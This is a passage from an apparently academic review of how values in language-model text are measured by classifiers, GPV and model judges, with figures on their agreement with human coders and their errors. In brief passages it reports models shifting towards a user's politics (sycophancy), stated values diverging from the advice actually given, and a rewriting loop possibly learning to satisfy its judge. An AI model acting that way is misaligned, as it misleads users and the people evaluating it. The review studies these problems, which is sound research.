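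Yeste and Rosso found that the probability threshold for assigning a value to a sentence mattered more than most changes to the classifier. They used DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to classify text rather than write it. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it scored 0.282. Rare values seldom reach that probability, so they chose a better threshold on a separate set of sentences, which raised the score to 0.315. Combining several classifiers gave 0.332, the highest score on the full ValueEval test set in any of the studies discussed here. Filtering out sentences that seemed to express no value beforehand didn't help, because the filter also discarded sentences that did express one.

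The threshold also affects any value profile based on the labels. Suppose a classifier assigns humility a probability above 0.5 in 10 of a model's 1,000 responses and above 0.2 in 60 of them. The model's humility score is then 1 per cent with a threshold of 0.5 and 6 per cent with a threshold of 0.2.

### More context, larger models or more knowledge

A sentence about migration may concern public safety, fairness or the economy, depending on the article around it. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (May 2026), Yeste and Rosso tested whether classifiers do better when they see more of the article. They also tested larger models and added moral knowledge from 58 short entries containing definitions of the values, advice for annotators and contrasts between similar values. For each input, a program picked the two entries closest in meaning.

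Two sizes of DeBERTa were trained on the ValueEval sentences, while three general language models received only instructions and definitions. The table shows macro F1 scores and gives model sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Sentence only | Whole document | Document and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (184 million) | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large (435 million) | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
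| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Providing the whole document helped the trained classifiers but not the general models. However, adding only two sentences on either side of the text being classified lowered the larger DeBERTa classifier's score from 0.242 to 0.207.

Adding entries from the definitions and guidelines raised every model's score by 0.013 to 0.030, regardless of the amount of context. To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced the chosen entries with random ones. The smaller DeBERTa scored 0.285 with the document alone, 0.311 with random entries and 0.314 with chosen ones, so most of its gain came from having any entries, even random ones. Gemma improved reliably only when the entries were relevant to the sentence.

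The added knowledge could also cause errors. In one article, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to maintain living standards. DeBERTa first labelled this sentence as caring. With the document and two entries on societal security, it labelled the sentence as societal security, which matched the annotators' label, but it also wrongly applied that label to another sentence in the article, about handling irregular arrivals better.

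Size alone did not help much, since the smallest model had the best score and no general model got above 0.241 in any condition. However, the general models saw no labelled examples, and all three date from 2024 or early 2025. The study is good evidence that a small model trained with little computing power on a lot of relevant data can beat a much larger model without such data, but we can infer little from it about how well the strongest current models would do.

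The hardest values were interpersonal conformity, independent thought and humility, for which the best systems scored only 0.133, 0.156 and 0.179 respectively. Rarity can't fully explain these low scores. Humility appeared in just 30 of the 14,569 test sentences, but interpersonal conformity appeared in 195, about as many as tradition (196), for which the best score was 0.458. Concern for nature was the easiest value, at 0.594, probably because texts about it use distinctive words. A profile from such a classifier would therefore be more reliable for concern for nature than for independent thought, which is unfortunate because advice often involves the user's own judgement.

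Another approach is to build Schwartz's circle of values into the classifier. In July 2026, Yeste and Rosso, in *Beyond Independent Labels*, adjusted a classifier's choices to favour combinations of neighbouring values and discourage combinations of opposed ones. The labels fitted the circle slightly better, but macro F1 barely changed, from 0.293 to 0.294. Because labels can fit the theory better without becoming more accurate, a good fit to the circle is weak evidence that a classifier's labels are right.

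All of these classifiers detect only whether a value is present, not whether the text supports or opposes it. Even a perfect one would report tradition in the Lisbon advice, although the advice opposes it. Some other classifiers do record stance. Epstein and colleagues mention one from 2024 that found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in a Reddit forum for vegans.

### How Generative Psychometrics for Values works

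Ye and colleagues developed Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV) to measure whether a text supports or opposes whatever value a researcher names. GPV turns free text into statements like those in a questionnaire, then scores the statements.

A program first cuts the text into pieces of about 250 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A general-purpose language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the original study, then rewrites each piece as a list of short "perceptions" meant to capture the author's outlook. An example is "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities."

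Next, a classifier called ValueLlama reads each perception together with the name of a value. Ye and colleagues made it by training Llama 3 8B on items from 44 psychological questionnaires and on a collection of situations that language models had labelled with values and people had checked. ValueLlama estimates the probability that the perception is relevant to the value, and the probabilities that it supports the value, opposes it or could do either depending on context. If relevance is above 0.5 and the verdict is "support" or "oppose", the perception's weight for that value is

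*w* = *p*(support) − *p*(oppose)

Otherwise, the perception has no weight for that value. The final score is the average of the weights, from −1 to 1.

Suppose GPT-3.5 turns part of the Lisbon advice into "Family custom should not decide where a person lives". If ValueLlama gives this sentence a probability of 0.05 for supporting tradition and 0.85 for opposing it, its weight is −0.80. If the only other relevant perception, from another response, has a weight of +0.60, the model's tradition score is −0.10.

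Because the score leaves out irrelevant perceptions, it measures how favourably the model treats a value when it comes up, but not how often it comes up. A model that strongly supports benevolence in one response out of 100 can get the same score as one that does so in every response. Ye and colleagues describe the scores as showing the relative importance of values, but importance should depend partly on frequency. In their results, all 17 language models scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on benevolence, so the scores do little to distinguish them.

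### Testing GPV on people and models

ValueLlama was tested on 50 values and 200 questionnaire items that it hadn't seen in training. It judged relevance correctly 90.0 per cent of the time and direction 91.5 per cent, compared with 79.8 and 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Because 146 of the 200 items supported their value, a classifier that always answered "support" would have scored 73 per cent on direction. ValueLlama is clearly better than that, but by less than its 91.5 per cent might imply.

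The team then applied the whole method to 791 blogs. Of 48,888 weights, 86.6 per cent had the same sign as the blogger's overall score for that value, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence of stability. But about 80 per cent of the weights were positive, because people usually write in favour of values rather than against them. Most weights would therefore have matched even if the bloggers had no stable differences.

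Comparing the blog scores with the Personal Values Dictionary gave very low correlations.

| Higher-order group | Correlation between GPV and the dictionary |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.042 |
| Conservation | 0.069 |
| Openness to change | 0.037 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.088 |

Among the ten basic values, the correlations ranged from almost exactly zero for power to 0.14 for achievement. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are weak but count them in the method's favour because they are positive. That reading is generous, because a correlation of 0.088 means that the two measures share less than 1 per cent of their variation. The low correlations provide almost no evidence that GPV is right, though they don't show that it is wrong either, since the dictionary is a poor standard to compare it with.

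GPT-4o wrote five open-ended questions about each value, usually dilemmas, and GPV scored the 17 language models' answers. Ye and colleagues compared GPV's results with those from standard questionnaires and from ValueBench, which turns questionnaire items into requests for advice. They examined four pairs of similar values from different theories, such as individualism and self-direction, whose scores should rise and fall together across models. The average correlation was 0.57 with GPV, 0.21 with questionnaires and −0.01 with ValueBench. GPV's scores also fitted Schwartz's circle of values better.

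This could mean that free text reveals a structure that questionnaires hide, or the structure could come from ValueLlama itself. ValueLlama learned from its training data which values go together, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this knowledge helps it produce more coherent results. If it tends to score "individualism" and "self-direction" similarly whenever it reads the same sentence, the two scores will correlate whatever the tested models are like. An independent labeller without this training would be a better test.

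The conformity scores also suggest that some of the pattern comes from the labeller. All 17 models scored between −0.65 and −0.11, and the bloggers averaged about −0.42. ValueLlama is given only the value's name, without Schwartz's definition, and in everyday English "conformity" often sounds like a criticism. A perception about being polite to one's parents might get a positive weight if the label were "respect for others' expectations". It is also possible that bloggers and chatbots really do share a dislike of conformity. Rerunning the same perceptions with definitions, or with several names for each value, would show how much the wording affects the scores.

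Ye and colleagues also used the value scores to predict which of two models was safer, according to the SALAD-Bench benchmark. Accuracy was 85.6 per cent with GPV, 67.8 per cent with ValueBench and 56.7 per cent with questionnaires, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The GPV figure was the best from 15 combinations of four value theories, and it came from Hofstede's cultural dimensions. With Schwartz's values alone, accuracy was 73 per cent. Each test used only four models, or six pairs, and the team repeated it with 30 random splits of the same 17 models.

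GPV had another advantage in this comparison because its scores came from the models' answers to 100 prompts from the benchmark's own data, while the other two methods used general questions about values. Predicting safety from answers to safety prompts is easier, and a plain count of refusals might have done nearly as well.

### What rewriting can add

GPV's weakest part is probably the step in which a model rewrites the text. The instructions for this step call for every perception to be "value-laden", which encourages the model to find a value even in a practical remark. It could rewrite "Keep your flat here for six months in case it goes wrong" as "I believe that a secure home matters more than adventure". ValueLlama would then score the rewritten sentence correctly, even though the original advice contained no such comparison.

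Four psychology-trained students checked the rewriting on 20 pieces of blog text, which had produced 88 perceptions. They accepted 89.7 per cent of the perceptions as value-laden and accurate about the author, and judged that the lists included 93.8 per cent of what they should. The results are decent, but the students saw the perceptions while judging them, which makes acceptance more likely. None of the text in the sample was written by a language model.

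Evidence from a different task shows that rewriting a text can change the values it expresses. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which language models rewrote people's comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads. Human annotators found fewer conservative values in the rewritten comments and more benevolence and universalism. Those models were producing constructive comments rather than extracting an author's views, so the shift in GPV could be much smaller. If it goes in the same direction, though, GPV would make different models look alike, because the same rewriting model would shift all their texts towards the same values.

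### From human writing to model prose

A classifier often does worse on text unlike its training data, a problem called domain shift. The ValueEval classifiers were trained on news and manifestos, and ValueLlama was trained largely on short statements that take a side. Language models, by contrast, often write long, polite answers that weigh several considerations.

Even a change in how common the values are can greatly affect a classifier's score. In *Eric Fromm at Touché*, Mishra and Morren (2024) describe entering ValueEval with GPT-3.5, which they gave a few labelled examples of each value. Its F1 was 0.63 on sets of sentences where they had tried to have each value present about half the time, but 0.23 on the competition's test set. They think the sets differed too much in their values and vocabulary.

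Much of such a fall can occur because fewer of the texts express the value. Suppose a classifier finds 70 per cent of the texts that express a value and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. If half of the texts express the value, its F1 is 0.74. If only 3 per cent do, about the average for a value in the ValueEval sentences, the same error rates produce nine wrong flags for every right one, and F1 drops to 0.17. Mishra and Morren's best result on the balanced sets, 0.70 with Llama 3 70B, therefore can't be compared with the 0.332 that Yeste and Rosso reached on the real test set.

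Moving to model prose changes the language as well as the frequencies. Consider an answer about police funding:

> Many residents feel safer with more patrols, while others worry about unfair treatment. Both concerns deserve weight.

A news classifier could reasonably detect societal security and concern for equality in the answer, but its labels wouldn't show that the answer takes no side between them. GPV might produce "I believe that community safety is essential", which leaves out the answer's balance. ValueLlama can label a statement's direction as dependent on context, but all 200 items in its accuracy test supported or opposed a value, so its 91.5 per cent accuracy doesn't measure how well it recognises neutral statements.

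Stock phrases can also mislead a classifier. If a model ends every answer about health or money by suggesting the user consult a professional, the classifier may label all of those answers as expressing the value of security. A human coder could apply a rule about routine disclaimers, but a classifier trained on newspapers probably had few examples of them in its training data.

These studies don't measure how much accuracy classifiers lose on text written by language models. In the May study, Yeste and Rosso left even tests on other human-written text for future work, partly because different datasets use categories that don't match one to one. Until someone measures a classifier's accuracy on the kind of text being coded, researchers shouldn't assume that its published accuracy holds.

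A researcher can estimate the loss with a few hundred of the model's own responses, plus extra examples of values that rarely appear. Coders label them without seeing the classifier's output, and the researcher then calculates precision and recall for each value. To separate the effect of style from that of content, the researcher can take human arguments that the classifier labels correctly and rewrite them in an assistant's voice, keeping the position and reasons the same. If coders still find the same values but the classifier doesn't, style is the problem, and training on labelled model responses would be a sensible remedy. For GPV, coders should label the original responses and the rewritten perceptions separately, because a value that appears only in the perceptions probably came from the rewriting.

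## Model judges: how they are built and how well they match people

A model judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4.1, that receives a text with coding instructions and returns labels. It needs no labelled training data. Researchers can give it much the same codebook they would give a person, and they can change a definition by editing a sentence instead of training a new classifier. They still need people to code some of the same texts to check whether its labels are right.

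### From instructions to labels

A judge's prompt usually contains the text, definitions, rules for doubtful cases, a few worked examples and the required answer format. Rakshit and colleagues split ValueJudge, the judge in their study of advice, into two stages. GPT-4.1-mini lists which of Schwartz's ten values are present in a response. GPT-4.1 then gives each listed value a direction (+1, −1 or 0), based only on the response's final recommendation. The second stage can't add values, so any value missing from the list counts as absent.

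Judges can define the same value very differently. Yeste and Rosso's published prompt for labelling single sentences defines stimulation as "excitement, novelty, and change", which would probably cover a move to Lisbon. ValueJudge uses a narrower definition that would not cover the move. It also limits benevolence to advice that puts a particular close person's welfare first, so a model doesn't get the label just for being helpful.

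ValueJudge's rules favour leaving values out. A value counts as present only if removing it would change the recommendation, and the judge should include a value only if it is at least 80 per cent certain that the value is a main driver of the advice. A language model that is "80 per cent certain" may not be right 80 per cent of the time, so this rule probably just makes the judge more cautious.

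The prompt also includes more than a dozen short examples, and not all of them fit the definitions. In one, advice about being honest with one's family is labelled as benevolence, although being honest does not necessarily put a relative's welfare first. The judge has to follow either the example or the definition.

ValueJudge returns machine-readable labels without explanations. Researchers could also ask it to quote the words that support each label, which would make errors easier to trace. Reviewers should still code the text blind first.

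For the Lisbon advice, the first stage would probably list self-direction and security. It would leave out benevolence, because the recommendation stays the same without the sentence about the sister. Tradition is harder to decide, because the advice rejects family custom but would still tell the user to go without the sentence that does so. If the first stage drops tradition, it is coded "absent" instead of −1, and the profile loses the only value that the advice opposes.

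### Checking ValueJudge against people

Rakshit and colleagues revised the definitions after comparing the judge's labels with human ones. Two annotators independently coded 240 responses, with a kappa of 0.81 on the full set of labels (absent, −1, 0 and +1). For presence alone, the paper gives 0.75 in its main text and 0.81 in an appendix.

The judge's agreement with human labels was lower, at about 0.62. The main text says this figure comes from 240 examples, while the appendix describes 160 texts whose labels two annotators settled together. The paper reports only one kappa for all ten values, so a reader can't tell whether the judge recognises self-direction as well as it recognises security.

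Human agreement of 0.81 is unusually high for this kind of task. In *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to build value profiles, three annotators marked values as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction. Across 2,000 response-value pairs, their kappa was 0.40.

Judges that rate strength have a similar problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared their judge's six-point ratings with people's in 3,060 cases and found a correlation of 0.48. Half of the ratings were for values that a classifier had already marked as irrelevant to the scenario. This probably made the task easier, because telling a relevant value from an irrelevant one is simpler than telling a 4 from a 5.

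### What ValueJudge found in 4,941 scenarios

ValueJudge was built to test whether a model's advice follows its stated values. For each scenario, GPT-4o first labelled whether advice to the user should encourage each value, discourage it or stay neutral. GPT-4o then wrote the advice, and ValueJudge coded it. The two sets of labels matched with a macro F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for random labels.

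In another condition, the model reasoned in four steps before giving advice. Rakshit and colleagues compared four models on 500 of the scenarios.

| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models. In GPT-4o, stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over into the advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training may favour socially acceptable answers.

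An F1 of 0.45 makes the match look worse than it is. On the full set of scenarios, GPT-4o's stated and coded values were 0.17 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to three or four of the ten values differing by one step, such as "encourage" versus "neutral".

Some of the mismatch also comes from the judge. Suppose a model's stated stance is to encourage a value in 50 cases and stay neutral in another 50, and its advice matches that stance every time. If the judge identifies only 35 of the 50 encouraged values and marks 5 of the neutral ones as encouraged, the average F1 for the two labels is 0.80, and a perfectly consistent model would appear inconsistent in 20 of the 100 cases.

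GPT-4o also rated the values using Schwartz's standard definitions, whereas ValueJudge used the stricter revised ones. GPT-4o often rated benevolence and self-direction as values it would encourage, but its advice matched these ratings hardly better than chance on either value. The detection prompt includes a specific warning to the judge against labelling these two values too freely. At least part of the gap between ratings and advice therefore probably comes from the different definitions.

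This objection applies less to the comparison between immediate and reasoned advice, because the same judge coded both. But if reasoning made the advice more balanced, the judge's rule of preferring 0 in doubtful cases would lower the match even if the model's priorities hadn't changed.

Rakshit and colleagues also used the judge's labels to guide rewrites of GPT-4o's advice. The match rose from 0.451 to 0.539 after one round and 0.577 after two. Excluding ties, raters who didn't know which version was which thought the rewritten advice fitted the stated values better in 68 per cent of comparisons after one round and 65 per cent after two. The rewriting helped, but the human ratings didn't improve after the second round. With only 60 scenarios, the ratings could easily have missed a small improvement. The second round may also have mainly taught the system to satisfy the judge.

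### Fourteen tasks from political science

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested model judges more broadly, using one concept from each of 14 published studies, such as negative campaigning or fiscal policy. Thirteen models and three people decided whether each concept was present in 100 texts per study. The people were the paper's authors, doctoral students with training in political science. They used the same written instructions as the models and did not practise or discuss difficult texts, so a properly trained team would probably have agreed more often.

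The students' alpha with each other averaged 0.61 on the more reliable half of the tasks. On those tasks, every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an alpha with the students between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other half, the students' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Recent models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

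A model can easily agree with people as well as they agree with each other when they hardly agree at all. The students' alpha on emotive rhetoric was −0.02, slightly worse than chance, so matching that level of agreement would be almost no evidence that a model's labels were right.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being better at the task. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, two models jointly chose labels that matched an individual annotator's 78 per cent of the time, while pairs of annotators matched each other only 62 per cent. If two people each independently choose the most common reading 78 per cent of the time, both will choose it in only 61 per cent of cases (0.78 × 0.78). A judge that always chooses that reading will match each person more often than they match each other.

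The political study also found that models matched a person's label less often on texts that other people disagreed about. The researchers compared the models' labels with one student's, and checked whether the other two students agreed with each other. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched the first student on 89 per cent of texts where the other two agreed and 66 per cent where they disagreed. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81 and 65 per cent.

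Five subject experts coded 20 texts each for two of the tasks. They agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time on texts the models labelled consistently, but only 60 per cent on texts the models labelled differently. Researchers can therefore use disagreement between models to choose texts for people to review, although this won't find errors that all the models share.

Clearer instructions helped too. For a task about an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers added better definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. The students were recoding texts they had already read, which may explain some of their improvement. The models had no memory of the first round, so their gains are better evidence that the new codebook helped. Two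 small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the students less than the recent models did. In the two tasks that the experts coded, crowd workers matched the students on 66 per cent of the texts that the models labelled consistently, while the models matched them on 96 per cent. This comparison favours the models because the researchers chose texts on which the models agreed. But crowd workers also did worse across the wider set of tasks, so they are a poor standard for checking a model judge.

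### Rituals in ethnographic texts

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They had seven models annotate 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures for 121 features. Some features were concrete, such as dancing, and others needed more interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. On the main set of 115 features, the best average F1 was only 0.41.

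For the other six features, all about people moving or making sounds together, two people had coded each text independently. Their average kappa was 0.57, and the models also tended to do better on the features they agreed on. People missed about half the cases where a feature was present but rarely reported one that was absent, whereas most models reported features too often.

Several differences from the political study could explain the result:

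- The texts were long, with a median of 653 words and a maximum of 8,924. Models were more likely to report absent features in longer texts.
- Fifteen of the main features had several options, such as levels of arousal from 0 to 5. The odds of detecting these correctly were about 90 per cent lower than for yes-or-no features.
- The instructions gave short definitions without a detailed codebook or worked examples.
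- The strongest models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, were older or smaller than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which took part in the political study.

The reference labels were also weaker, because a single expert had coded nearly all of the 115 features. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings. The models also agreed with each other much less than people did, with an average kappa of 0.23. But this average includes a very small Llama model that marked features as present in almost every text, so it is a poor guide to how well two strong models would agree.

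Coding values in advice resembles both tasks in some ways. The responses are usually shorter than the ritual descriptions, but the judge often has to consider ten values at once and infer some of them from the recommendations. We therefore expect a detailed codebook to help, and separate yes-or-no decisions to be more reliable than ratings of strength.

### Values in two-hour interviews

Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, tested models on Schwartz's values using 12 interviews with residents of China. Each interview lasted about two hours and covered the person's hopes, worries and social concerns. Six experts in ethnographic analysis chose the most prominent values in each interview, and a majority vote determined the top three of Schwartz's ten. Agreement among the experts, measured by alpha, was 0.39.

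Four models then ranked the values under eight combinations of prompt and input, with the interview either whole or in pieces.

| Labeller | Match on the top three (F1) | Match on their order (rank-biased overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| One expert against the others | 58.2 | 52.0 |

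Qwen3 and the average expert each got about 1.7 of the three values right. Picking three of the ten values at random would get 0.9 right on average. Qwen3 was much worse than the experts at putting the values in order, so it would be a poor choice for studying which value matters most to someone.

Kostina and colleagues also tested whether the models were uncertain about the same values as the experts. They measured how much each model's choice of a value varied across prompts, then compared this with how much the experts varied. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen3 and between 0.31 and 0.38 for the others. Llama varied much less than the experts, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. DeepSeek varied almost exactly as much as the experts overall, but largely on different values.

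In the political study, small changes to the prompt altered most models' labels more often on texts that people disagreed about, which is another reason to treat variation as a warning sign. Goodall and colleagues also asked some models the same question ten times. Consistent answers were more often right, but not always. When at least 91 per cent of the answers agreed, the most common answer was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when no more than half agreed.

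Combining three models by majority vote raised F1 by about 9.5 points over their average. Some of this gain probably came from outvoting DeepSeek, which was far weaker than the rest. A researcher who left DeepSeek out from the start would gain less from voting.

### Panels that score stance

Many studies of political stance combine scores from a panel of judges. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how far 13 models move towards a user's politics. They averaged three judges' scores for each response, on a scale from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). When the user had revealed nothing, every pair of judges agreed closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.91.

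The study focused on how much the score shifted when the user revealed a political identity, an opinion or both. When the user revealed both, the judges' correlations on the shift ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. Lower agreement is expected because a shift is the difference between two scores and contains the errors of both. Subtraction also removes much of what the judges agreed on, such as which responses leaned left in the first place.

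Three volunteers rated 100 responses from this most difficult condition. Their average ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.63, so the two share about 40 per cent of their variance. A correlation this size is enough to detect a large average shift, but far too weak to trust the score of a single response.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a much closer match. Three members of the research team rated 200 responses from open-weight models on a five-point scale, and their median rating correlated at 0.85 with the median from three model judges. The two medians were within one point of each other 95 per cent of the time and on the same side of neutral 80.5 per cent of the time. The average correlation was 0.79 between pairs of judges and 0.77 between pairs of people.

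The 0.85 is higher than both because a median smooths out individual quirks. If medians behave like averages, the correlation between a group of three people and a group of three judges is

*r* = 3*c* / √((1 + 2*a*)(1 + 2*b*))

where *a* is the average correlation between two people, *b* is the average between two judges and *c* is the average between one person and one judge. With *a* = 0.77, *b* = 0.79 and *r* = 0.85, *c* comes to about 0.73. A single judge therefore matched a single person slightly less well than two people matched each other.

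The two studies' results are hard to compare because Fu and colleagues deliberately checked their most difficult condition, while Macmillan-Scott and colleagues spread their sample evenly across topics. The human check behind the higher figure also covered only open-weight models, and the judges agreed much less about responses from the three closed models.

| Pair of judges | Correlation, open-weight | Same category, open-weight | Correlation, closed | Same category, closed |
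|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and Command A | 0.75 | 73.0% | 0.56 | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout | 0.70 | 70.2% | 0.44 | 39.7% |
| Command A and Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 78.1% | 0.62 | 57.8% |

The categories are against, neutral and in favour. Perhaps the closed models hedge more, which would give the judges less evidence of a stance. Hedging seems to have caused trouble for people too, since one annotator gave more middle ratings than the others, apparently because they treated hedged responses as neutral. Even if hedging is not the reason, the 0.85 doesn't show that scores on the closed models are reliable.

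### Why agreement among judges isn't enough

Model judges, like human coders, can agree because they make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely because language models are trained on much of the same text and judges on a panel usually receive the same prompt. In the interview study, for example, all four models assigned security more often than the experts did.

A panel of judges removes only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose each of three judges mislabels 20 per cent of texts. A majority vote will be wrong on about 10 per cent if their errors are independent, but on 20 per cent if they all make the same errors, even though the judges will then agree perfectly.

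Judges can also agree on a comparison but disagree about the amounts. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini looked for Schwartz's ten values in the morals that people and GPT-4o had drawn from stories. Both judges found values more often in GPT-4o's morals than in people's, but they differed widely on people's. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9 per cent of the human morals, compared with 4.8 per cent for Gemini. For GPT-4o's morals, the figures were 2.6 and 0.1 per cent. These results don't show what human coders would have found.

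### Ranking models with unreliable labels

A judge that labels single texts poorly may still rank models correctly. Suppose model A supports security in 60 per cent of its responses and model B in 40 per cent. The judge finds only 60 per cent of the true cases and wrongly marks 30 per cent of the others. It will mark 48 per cent of A's responses (36 + 12) and 42 per cent of B's (24 + 18) as supporting security, which shrinks the gap between the models from 20 points to 6. With enough responses, A will still reliably score higher, even though the judge gets about one label in three wrong and its kappa is only 0.30.

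The ranking is right only because the judge makes errors at the same rate for both models. If B's writing style leads the judge to mark 45 per cent of the other responses wrongly, B's score rises to 51 per cent and B overtakes A. Collecting more responses would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

Scoring methods also tend to agree more after their scores are averaged. *STONIC* found higher correlations between its methods when it compared whole models than when it compared single answers, and it warns against treating such agreement as evidence that the labels on individual answers are valid.

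Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' results depended on the judge in a similar way. All three judges found that politically loaded wording or premises had an average effect in the same direction for all ten models. But the judges disagreed about how often a change of wording moved an open-weight model's free-text answer to the other side of an issue. This rate depends on whether individual scores fall above or below neutral, and it was 7.8 per cent with Command A as the only judge and 20.5 per cent with Llama 4 Scout.

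## Labelling errors that change a value profile

A judge's accuracy doesn't show how much its errors will distort a value profile, because that also depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose a model writes 100 responses, of which 50 mainly express universalism and 50 mainly express benevolence. One judge mislabels 10 of each as the other. It makes 20 errors but still reports 50 of each. Another judge mislabels 10 of the universalism responses as benevolence and gets everything else right. It makes half as many errors but reports 40 universalism responses and 60 benevolence responses.

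Labelling errors in both directions still change an uneven profile. If the true split were 80 to 20 and the judge mislabelled a fifth of each group as the other, the reported split would be 68 to 32. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same, whereas errors in only one direction can reverse it.

### Neighbouring values

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* measured which of Schwartz's ten values language models mistake for which others. The researchers gave 21 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value, and asked them to rank the three values that each text expressed most clearly. They left one model out of the main analysis because it often returned unusable answers. The other 20 ranked the right value first 68.3 per cent of the time and included it in their three choices 89.2 per cent of the time.

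"Right" here means matching a label that two other models had already agreed on. ValueLlama, the classifier behind GPV, labelled a pool of 70,649 texts, and GPT-4.1-mini relabelled 43,165 of them. The two models chose the same value for about a third of these, and the researchers kept 100 of the highest-scoring texts for each value. This selection favours clear examples, so accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary advice. Mistakes that the two models share could also end up in the reference labels. The human coding gives some protection against this, because the main confusions all remained when the researchers looked only at the 611 texts for which both human annotators chose the reference label.

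In 50.9 per cent of errors, the wrong label was next to the correct value on Schwartz's circle, compared with the 24.4 per cent that would be expected if each model's wrong labels were shuffled at random. Eight confusions between specific values recurred across models, and in several of them the error was usually in the same direction, with one value mistaken for the other rather than the reverse.

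| Value in the text | Label the models gave | How often | Reverse error | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone becomes care for particular people |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Signs of pleasure outweigh novelty |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | Following a rule becomes the safety it brings |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | An inherited custom becomes obedience |

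The causes come from the researchers' reading of 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same mistake.

Suppose a model's responses contain 30 universalism statements and 10 benevolence statements. At the rates in the table, a judge mislabels about 9 of the 30 as benevolence and makes hardly any errors in the other direction. Its counts are about 21 for universalism and 19 for benevolence, so the gap shrinks from 20 to about 3.

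This example understates the error because it ignores confusions with the other eight values. Across all the texts, the models recognised universalism only 47.5 per cent of the time and benevolence 81.8 per cent. At those rates, the judge would label about 15 statements as universalism, 17 as benevolence and 8 as other values. The resulting profile would put benevolence (concern for friends and family) ahead of universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), even though most of the model's statements expressed universalism.

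Individual judges can be much worse than the average. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite 3.3 8B labelled 66 per cent of the stimulation texts as hedonism. These last two judges would therefore produce nearly opposite profiles from advice that recommended pleasure and novelty equally. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, was right 85.9 per cent of the time and made most of these confusions much less often. The strongest current models may do better.

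### A lean towards openness to change

Reporting only the four higher-order groups would hide the confusion between universalism and benevolence, since both belong to self-transcendence. But 55.5 per cent of all errors crossed between groups. These errors raised the share of openness to change by 4.91 percentage points, from about 30 to 35 per cent. Conservation fell by 3.00 points and self-transcendence by 1.78, while self-enhancement barely changed.

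Milkova and Rudnev found a similar lean when they compared GPT-4 with experts on posts from VKontakte. They looked for posts where the model's labels and the experts' shared no higher-order group. Of 314 posts that the experts placed in conservation, GPT-4 moved 31 (9.9 per cent) to openness to change, but it moved only 6 of 335 posts (1.8 per cent) the other way. For instance, the experts coded posts about a healthy lifestyle as conservation, while GPT-4 seemed to treat them as self-improvement. GPT-4 also moved 10 per cent of self-transcendence posts to openness to change.

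Both studies used Russian text, so the lean may not appear in other languages. But researchers who find that a model favours independence and novelty over tradition should check whether the judge produced part of that result.

### Rules for the boundaries, and more than one label

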